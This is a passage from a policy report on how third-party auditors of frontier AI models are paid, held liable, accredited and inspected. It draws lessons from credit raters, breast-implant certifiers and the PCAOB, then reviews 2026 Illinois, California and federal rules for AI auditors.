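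The agencies could do this because the market needed ratings and only a few firms could supply them. AI evaluators would have similar power if a law required their reports before a model's release. The liability was never applied in practice, so it is unclear whether it would have made ratings more careful. Dodd-Frank also made agencies easier to sue in other ways, and in 2015 Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied the Act's broader effects. They found that agencies afterwards gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. This looks like self-protection, although the Act changed much else at the same time.

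### A billion-dollar loss and a small evaluator

Under a negligence rule, an evaluator pays for harm if it took less care than a reasonable evaluator would have and that care would have prevented the harm. In theory, this leads it to run every test that is worth its cost. Suppose missing a flaw would lead to a $1 billion loss, and an extra $500,000 test cuts the chance of missing it from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The test reduces the expected loss by $1 million, which is more than it costs. An evaluator that expected to pay the whole $1 billion if skipping the test led to the loss would therefore run it.

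The hypothetical evaluator from the first section takes in $10 million a year. If it has $5 million in assets, it can lose at most $5 million in court, so the test saves it only $5,000 in expected damages (0.1 percent of $5 million). The threat of a lawsuit alone would justify the test only if the evaluator had about $500 million to lose. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

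Even with a $50 million insurance policy, the test saves the evaluator and its insurer only about $55,000 combined, far less than it costs. The insurer can encourage care by charging careful evaluators less, but it has to be able to identify them, and AI evaluation has almost no claims history from which to judge. Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest losses at any price, particularly if one flaw could produce claims against several evaluators at once.

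A victim of a dangerous AI model would also find it harder to sue than Schmitt did. Schmitt knew which implants she had received and who had certified them. Someone injured by a biological weapon would have to show that a particular model helped make it, that a careful evaluator would have found the danger, and that a more candid report would have stopped the release. The last point may be impossible to prove if the developer was free to ignore the report.

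Courts may also struggle to decide what counts as careful. Courts in two neighbouring countries disagreed about whether a certifier of breast implants should have compared the manufacturer's purchases with its output, even though that is an ordinary check in a mature industry. Testing methods for AI change within months. A judge in 2034 might have to decide what a reasonable evaluator would have tried in 2027, already knowing which attack eventually worked.

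An evaluator worried about liability can protect itself without testing any better, by filling its report with caveats or by agreeing only to run a named set of questions and give no opinion on whether the model is safe. TÜV Rheinland relied partly on such a limit in its defence, stressing that its role was to verify PIP's procedures and not to test the implants.

### Terms for AI evaluators

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill, would remove most of this liability. If a model causes a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed evaluator, or IVO, that had audited it only for "willful misconduct", whether under federal or state law. Only those who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of people injured or killed, could bring such a suit.

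The draft takes its definition of that term from a statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit, so recklessness is not enough. The victim would have to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil suits. The victim would also have to describe the misconduct in detail before getting access to the IVO's documents, where the proof would normally be. One passage still refers to a "covered countermeasure" administered to the victim, apparently a leftover from the medical statute.

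The exception does not cover financial losses. The draft counts damage of more than $1 billion as a catastrophe, but if an AI cyberattack destroyed that much property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue an IVO even if it had lied. The immunity would expire with the rest of the audit section after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the draft does not specify whether the immunity would still cover audits done before it expired.

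Lawmakers have other options. Germany, for example, caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million but has no cap for gross negligence. The table applies four possible rules to the $1 billion loss and the evaluator with $5 million in assets. The table's insurance amounts and liability cap are invented.

| Rule | Most that victims could recover for carelessness | Main weakness |
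|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no insurance | $5 million | Bankrupts the evaluator and leaves 99.5 percent of the loss unpaid |
| Negligence, with compulsory insurance of $50 million | $55 million | Depends on insurers being willing to sell cover and able to judge care |
| Liability capped at $20 million, with insurance to match | $20 million | Limits the incentive to prevent very large losses |
| Immunity except for wilful misconduct | Nothing | Leaves punishment to the regulator |

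There is a reasonable case for protecting evaluators from liability. The developer builds the model, profits from it and decides to release it, so it should bear most of the cost of a disaster. A single lawsuit could close a small non-profit evaluator even if the evaluator won. Heavy liability would also favour evaluators with large balance sheets, which tend to be consultancies with other business to lose, such as Accenture.

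Even with immunity, an IVO could lose its licence. The draft requires the regulator to revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. If the hypothetical evaluator keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, losing three years of work would cost it $7.5 million, more than it could lose in court. The regulator could also act without there being a victim, but it would have to be willing to put an evaluator out of business when there may be few others. Revocation also wouldn't compensate anyone who had been harmed.

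The larger problem is that the clause protects evaluators only against claims over catastrophes. A developer could still sue over a harsh report, claiming that it was wrong or broke a confidentiality agreement, and that it prevented a product launch. The clause would therefore protect an evaluator that carelessly missed a danger, but might leave one that reported a danger liable. This adds to the pressure to be lenient that developers already exert through fees and access.

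A better rule would protect accurate reports and honest opinions from suits by developers, but leave evaluators liable for carelessness about facts they can control, such as whether they ran the tests they reported, disclosed what they could not examine, and followed up records that contradicted each other. Compulsory insurance could cover these claims up to a cap, with no cap for recklessness or deceit. Courts would rarely have to decide whether an evaluator's overall judgement of a model was reasonable, but they could still hold an evaluator liable for failing to follow up a contradiction like the one in PIP's records, which showed 20,000 implants but no gel.

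## United States audit inspectors: accrediting and checking the auditors

French courts were still ruling on PIP's certifier in 2024, fourteen years after health inspectors found the industrial gel. A public authority can act sooner than a court by deciding who may inspect and checking samples of their work. The United States has had such an authority for company audits since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and several AI proposals use it as a model.

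### Registration, accreditation, certification and inspection

People often use these words loosely, but they describe different checks:

- Registration puts an organisation on an official list, sometimes after little more than a form and a fee. According to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), 863 of the 1,444 firms on the PCAOB's register do none of the audits it oversees.
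- Accreditation means that an authority has examined an organisation and found it competent and impartial for a stated kind of work.
- Certification of a person shows that someone has passed an exam or met a professional standard. A certified tester can still work for an employer with a serious conflict of interest.
- Inspection of finished work tests whether the evidence behind a completed audit or evaluation supports its conclusion.

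Gujarat's regulator certified its pollution auditors but did not inspect their finished work, and many of them sold false reports.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the main accreditation standards. Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation bodies themselves must be impartial, may not sell the services they accredit, and must reassess each accredited organisation at least every five years.

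ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, so it is the closest fit for an organisation that runs benchmarks on AI models. A laboratory must have competent staff, keep records that let someone else repeat a test, estimate the uncertainty in its results and show that its methods suit their purpose. Evaluators could meet most of these requirements now, but for many AI dangers nobody has shown how well a test score predicts real harm.

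ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which rely more on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition sorts them into three types by independence. A type A body is independent of everyone with a stake in the item it inspects and may not design, make, supply or maintain it. A type B body is an in-house unit that inspects only for its own organisation. A type C body may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies such items, and may also inspect for outsiders, provided that it keeps inspection separate from that other work. A developer's own test team would be type B. Accenture, which helps to sell Claude, would have trouble qualifying as type A to inspect Claude. The types do not specify who chooses and pays the inspection body, so even a type A body can work under the client-pays model.

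ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures for handling AI risks. The certificate covers those procedures, not the model. TÜV Rheinland's approval of the breast implant maker PIP likewise covered its quality system.

### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies and broker-dealers fund most of its work through an annual fee, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The fee is compulsory, so a company that dislikes what inspectors wrote about its auditor cannot stop paying.

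Firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies get an inspection every year, and the rest get one at least every three years. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the steps:

1. Inspectors choose which audits to review, some for their risk and some at random. The firm has no say.
2. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members.
3. If the work looks inadequate, they discuss it with the firm and then send a written comment, which the firm may answer.
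4. The board publishes a report. Its most serious findings, in "Part I.A", concern audits in which the firm signed without enough evidence for its opinion. The report hides the clients' names.
5. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months.
6. Inspectors can refer a case for enforcement, and the board can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

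The 12-month rule gives firms a strong reason to fix their procedures, but it keeps investors from learning about the problem in the meantime.

Inspectors see what the auditor kept and what the client published. They cannot question the client's managers or open its books, so they can tell that evidence was missing but often not whether the accounts were wrong. The backchecks in Gujarat, by contrast, measured the pollution again.

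Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

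Smaller firms tend to do worse. The deficiency rate across all inspected firms was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66 percent for brokerage audits in 2025. These figures overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors select audits that are more likely to have problems.

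Serious penalties are much rarer than findings. The board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and imposed about $17.6 million in penalties, half the previous year's total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### The leak to KPMG

An audit firm that knows which files inspectors will open can tidy those files and neglect the others. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought a confidential list of KPMG audits due for review. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked later plans while looking for a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG partners had staff recheck the selected audits and revise some working papers.

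The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. Two years later, KPMG paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over the leak and over cheating by staff on training exams.

Audit firms had no say in the PCAOB's funding or its choice of audits to inspect, but its inspectors still hoped for careers at those firms. An AI inspectorate would be at least as exposed to this conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and cite research on the social ties between the two groups. Cooling-off periods would help, and the inspectorate could also draw its random sample late and show it to very few people.

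### A regulator under pressure

The PCAOB still has its legal powers, but it depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision from the final bill. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the members. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52 percent. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, subject to the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

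The new leadership plans to rely more on the firms. The chair wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky audits and says this could let them inspect more, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports.

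This makes the 2025 results hard to interpret. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, doubts them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year, and Kramer calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance of a drop that large occurring by chance. The report dates were also unusually spread out, from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Audit firms may secretly challenge draft findings before the board and then before the SEC. Kramer suspects that some of them did so successfully, but admits he is speculating. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, which improved the most, and neither body has confirmed that they stayed out of EY's case.

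Outsiders cannot tell better auditing from softer inspection, because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential. The improvement could have innocent explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and inspectors may have picked an easier set of audits. The Big Four's rate was only 12 percent in 2020, so low figures are not new. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a good deal, although they have less political influence.

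### Does inspection improve audits?

Some of the best evidence on PCAOB inspections comes from countries that blocked them. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use an auditor from home, and for years China and several European countries did not let the PCAOB inspect those auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed observably before inspections began, so the gap is probably not just due to cooperating countries having better auditors.

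Song (2012), in *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*, found much the same using 402 companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. Song also compared clients' accounts before and after 174 first inspections abroad. Abnormal accruals, the indirect sign of manipulated profits used in the Korean and Danish research, fell after inspection. Auditors' warnings that a client might not survive became more common in only one of two samples of struggling companies. The improvements were mostly limited to clients of the Big Four's foreign affiliates, clients in common-law countries, and clients in places where the PCAOB worked with a local regulator. An inspectorate may therefore achieve less where auditors face little other pressure.

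Inspection seems to change how an audit firm works in general. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied audit clients in 55 countries whose shares were not listed in the United States. Their auditors improved more after a first PCAOB inspection than they had under the threat of one. Within the United States, DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors with more deficiencies in their internal control audits later issued more adverse opinions, and that these opinions were warranted. Audit fees also rose.

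*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' unexpected profits or losses after PCAOB inspections began. The share-price response grew by almost 20 percent relative to that of foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. For example, a surprise that would have moved a share price by 1 percent before inspections would now move it by nearly 1.2 percent. Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect around the same time, but the result was even stronger for companies exempt from the Act's main rule on internal controls. It also held among small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years. Gipper and Leuz had both held posts at the PCAOB, which did not fund the study.

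Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used the PCAOB's records on individual audits and found that those with a warning about the company's survival were more likely to contain deficiencies. Auditors may add the warning to protect themselves when their work is thin, so this finding slightly lowers confidence that more warnings mean better audits. Several other common measures of audit quality did match the inspectors' findings.

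Researchers have made a better case for inspection than for rotating audit firms or banning auditors from advising the companies they audit. Inspection could also change the decision of the hypothetical evaluator from the first section. If inspectors reviewed 30 percent of evaluations and recognised a softened report half the time, the chance of exposure would rise from 5 percent to about 19 percent, just enough to make candour the better choice.

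### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for published assessments of auditors' work. Voluntary funding from AI companies would expose these assessments to the same developer influence that auditors face, so the PCAOB's compulsory fee is the better model.

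Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit, not the auditor. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and accept that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The labels would help readers because an excellent evaluator can still produce a level 1 report if the developer shows it very little.

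Kalkar and colleagues would recognise evaluators in stages. For now, the authority would check an evaluator's expertise, conflicts of interest and quality controls, with simpler paperwork for small organisations. Once validated methods exist, evaluators would have to use them to be recognised. Each evaluator would be recognised only for specified kinds of work, so one approved for classroom tutoring software could not automatically test a model's cyberattack skills.

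The authority would then review some finished evaluations, chosen at random, because the stakes were high, or after credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and would receive no new assignments after repeated failures. The system would also need a limit on confidentiality clauses like the EU's for ship classification societies.

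### Tests with a known answer

Kalkar and colleagues also borrow the blind proficiency test from forensic science. An outside provider adds an invented case to a laboratory's ordinary work, and the analysts do not know which case it is. ISO/IEC 17043 sets rules for such providers.

In AI, a provider could weaken a model's safeguard in a known way and submit the model to an evaluator as a normal job. Backchecks are poorly suited to open-ended probing, and this test would help because the planted flaw gives the evaluator something to find. If the evaluator believes that a paying developer sent the model, the test also shows whether the evaluator will report bad news to a client.

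One or two such tests prove little. An evaluator that finds only half of all planted flaws has a 19 percent chance of finding at least four of five, but less than a 1 percent chance of finding at least 16 of 20. The provider needs a developer's help to make the disguise convincing, and that developer must not warn the evaluator. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

### Is it too early to accredit?

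In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government compared certifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms, and chose to begin with people. A consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills AI assurance requires, and may later build a certification or registration scheme.

The roadmap gives two main reasons for not relying on accreditation yet. Assurance firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and accreditors have few technical standards to apply. Certifying methods could also suggest a consensus that does not exist, and might shut out small firms. Approval under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many applicants. Meanwhile UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, is developing accreditation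 for organisations that certify AI management systems.

The variety of services matters less for frontier models. The roadmap covers a market of more than 524 companies, but only a handful of organisations test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and an accreditor could write requirements for that work alone. Certifying people first also does little for independence, because a tester's certificate does not show who pays the tester's employer.

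The lack of valid evaluation methods is a more serious objection. An accreditor can confirm that an evaluator followed its written procedure without knowing whether the procedure detects danger, and the certificate may then make a weak test look authoritative. Accreditation would also favor large consultancies, which could handle the paperwork most easily. If it costs $200,000 a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for an evaluator that earns $10 million and 20 percent for a newcomer that earns $1 million.

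Kalkar and colleagues reply that an authority can start with what it can verify today. This is convincing for conflicts of interest and records, because an authority can check whether a tester owns shares in the developer, or whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported, without having a validated test for biological danger. It is less convincing for competence, because an examiner has to know what good testing looks like. Blind tests partly solve this problem, because the examiner can check whether an evaluator found a planted flaw without having to judge its method.

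Readers could still mistake a licence based on checks of conflicts of interest and records for proof that the evaluator's tests work. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. That disclosure should appear beside the conclusion, where readers will see it.

New evaluators would do better under a system that made entry easy but inspected their work closely. An authority could register any evaluator that declares its conflicts of interest and agrees to open its records, and spend most of its budget on reviewing finished work. A three-person team could then earn harder assignments through blind tests instead of years in business. But developers could seek out a weak evaluator before inspectors reached it, so the authority would have to publish its findings quickly. The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections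 in August 2026. With a similar delay, a developer that releases a model every two months would have replaced the tested model several times before the findings came out.

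## California, Illinois and Congress: the first rules for AI auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Two months later California passed two laws about who may do such work. Illinois neither licenses nor registers auditors, while California will register them but does not require frontier developers to hire one. In both states the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

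### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028, to audit its compliance with the Act's main section. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

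The main section requires a developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer kept its own promises, not whether its safeguards are good enough. That is mostly right, but the same section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a conscientious auditor would have to check some of the developer's public claims about its models.

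An audit against a developer's own framework is easier to pass if the framework promises little. The NYU centre points out that several existing frameworks are too vague to audit, with commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but leaves the substance to the developer.

The Act's rules on independence are short:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
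- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.
- The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts among the people who did the work.
- The lead auditor must sign the report.

The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a contract to supply the developer with a monitoring tool might not. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from judging a safeguard it helped to design. It also sets no limit on how long an auditor may serve or how much of its income may come from one developer. A developer may change auditors every year without giving a reason, and the new auditor has no right to see the previous auditor's unresolved findings.

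Auditors get a legal right to see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is an improvement on one-off contracts. However, the Act does not mention staff interviews or tests on the models, and the developer may forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove documents. These restrictions protect secrets but would make the audit hard to check later, because American audit inspectors work mainly from the papers that auditors keep, and an AI auditor in Illinois may have few.

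The developer also publishes the report, posting a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days and sending the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. When the two authorities ask for access to the report, the developer may redact that version too. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU's limit on confidentiality clauses for ship classification societies.

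The yearly requirement gives auditors a kind of leverage that AI evaluators have mostly lacked, because a developer whose auditor resigns has to find another. But developers also have a new reason to look for a lenient auditor, since a critical report can now hurt them more. When a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and an audit report is an obvious source of evidence. The penalties are small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered, but the publicity might hurt more.

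The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. But the developer could face legal trouble if the attorney general decided that its audit was not truly independent, so a cautious developer may avoid the most obvious conflicts of interest.

### California registers auditors

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

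That definition leaves out much of what frontier evaluators do. California's own frontier AI law does not require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer invites an evaluator to test a new model for cyberattack skills and no law requires the test, the evaluator would probably not have to register.

To register, an auditor submits contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency does not examine the auditor's competence, and the public register must state that a listing is not an endorsement. This makes the scheme much closer to the American audit regulator's list of firms than to accreditation.

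AB 1405 sets much more detailed conduct rules than Illinois does. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. Its report must disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help readers see when a developer had withheld something. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

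The auditor must keep the documentation behind its results for ten years, so it could hardly agree to a ban on keeping records of the kind Illinois allows. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It does not have to inspect finished audits routinely, so it may never learn that an auditor softened a report if both the auditor and the client are satisfied with it.

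A licensed accounting firm satisfies the independence rules by following its profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against it. This separate treatment is reasonable because accounting firms already face professional discipline, but it also gives them an advantage over a small research organisation that has to work out how to comply with a new law.

### A voluntary designation

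SB 813 adds a higher status, that of designated IVO. The signed version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. No developer has to use an IVO.

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has qualified staff and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. It should also have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. The agency will have to decide how strictly to interpret this requirement, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. A strict interpretation could exclude an evaluator that runs its tests on a developer's computers or relies on free access to its models, while a loose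 one would add little to the ban on control by the developer.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts that impair independence, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO reports every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding and governance, but it does not have to report its findings.

### What the drafts lost

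Earlier versions of AB 1405 had two 12-month cooling-off periods. One would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company after the audit, but legislators removed it, according to the CalMatters page. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. A tester could therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends, and can still hope for an offer during the audit even if the developer never mentions one.

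The earlier draft also barred an audit if the company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law keeps the 12-month period but only stops an auditor from assigning a person who, during that time, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. This change is sensible because a blanket ban could exclude someone who had worked on an unrelated product.

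SB 813 changed even more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have helped developers in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. If an approved private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

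Dropping the presumption removed developers' main reason to volunteer for certification. It probably also protected certifiers from pressure to be lenient, because if a certificate could defeat a large lawsuit, developers would have had a strong reason to choose whoever granted it most easily.

Legislators also dropped a proposed AI standards commission. It would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The agency now has to consider existing standards when it sets criteria for auditors, but it does not have to write standards for the audits.

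### The laws applied

The hypothetical evaluator from the first section earns 40 percent of its revenue from one developer. It helped design that developer's biology test. Two of its staff came from the developer last year, and one of them still owns shares in the developer.

AB 1405 would keep this evaluator from auditing its own biology test, and might keep the two former employees off the team, depending on what they did at the developer and exactly when they left. It would probably also require the shares to be sold. The shares might also violate the Illinois rules, though it is unclear whether an employee's holding counts as the auditor's own interest. The Illinois rules would not clearly prevent the evaluator from auditing its own test.

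Neither state limits the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, which is 40 percent in the first section's example and matters most under its inequality. In that example, the evaluator expects to lose $900,000 by being candid and $250,000 by softening its report. California's threat of removal from the register raises the penalty for exposure. If removal cost the evaluator $7.5 million, its total profit over three years, and the chance of exposure were 5 percent, the expected cost of softening would rise to about $625,000, still less than that of candour. This overstates the deterrent, because a removed auditor could still do work that falls outside the register. The agency can adopt further independence standards, so it could limit income from one client without new legislation.

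| Mechanism | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | None, but the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" | Compulsory register from 2029, with no test of competence | Voluntary designation, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Rotation | None | None | None |
| Assignment | None | None | None |
| Ban on advisory work | No express ban | Auditor may not evaluate its own work | Agency must consider conflicts of interest |
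| Publication | Developer publishes a redacted report | Report goes to the audited company | IVO reports on its methods and funding |
| Liability | Fines for developers only | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Suspension or loss of designation |

None of the three laws provides for auditor rotation, assignment of auditors to developers, joint audits or payment from a common fund. None gives auditors a right to publish without the developer's consent, or gives victims a new right to sue a careless auditor. The strongest evidence from any other industry, which comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, supports a package built on two of these missing measures, assignment and payment from a common fund. American legislators have mostly adopted the parts of the accountants' code that do not change the client-pays model.

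### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment. It also promises an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

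Asking whether controls work is harder and more useful than asking whether a company followed its own framework. But the accord does not define independence, as the head of the assurance firm Schellman has pointed out. Each company could therefore decide whether a business partner, an investor's affiliate or the designer of its safeguards qualifies. The board committee is a sensible addition because it gives an auditor someone to report to above the managers whose work is under review, but its members still owe their duties to the company, not the public.

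The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have the expertise to find faults in each other's models, but they benefit from a rival's bad results and may share an interest in keeping the checks light. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

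The accord leaves open that its steps could later become law. Illinois already lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal text must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, along with comparable incident reporting. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor, with no definition of who counts as one, would probably not qualify.

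### Bills in Congress

Federal legislation had stalled by the time of the accord. Duball reported that Trump still opposed it and that Congress was at an impasse, so the proposals mainly show what lawmakers were considering.

The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would go further than California's register by licensing IVOs, and would largely shield them from lawsuits over catastrophes. California can punish an auditor for breaking rules of conduct, whereas under the draft an auditor would lose its licence over a bad outcome. That would give evaluators a strong reason to find problems, but a careful evaluator could lose its licence over a danger that nobody yet knew how to test for. Some might therefore refuse to evaluate the riskiest models. The draft's audit provisions are also limited to three years, which leaves little time to recover the cost of building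 an evaluation business.

*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a text dated 22 July, defines a "critical safety incident" much as Illinois does, but more broadly. It counts any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and any loss of control of the model, while Illinois counts these events only if they cause death or injury. The definition affects audits because an auditor who checks incident reporting can fault a developer only for omitting something it was required to report. In Illinois, a developer could fail to report that a foreign government had stolen its most dangerous model and still pass that part of its audit, provided the theft had not yet hurt anyone.

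### Is it too early?

Industry groups mostly objected that the laws came too soon. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. The Springfield Business Journal reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". OpenAI and Anthropic, however, supported the bill. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations that the NYU centre says industry heavily influenced.

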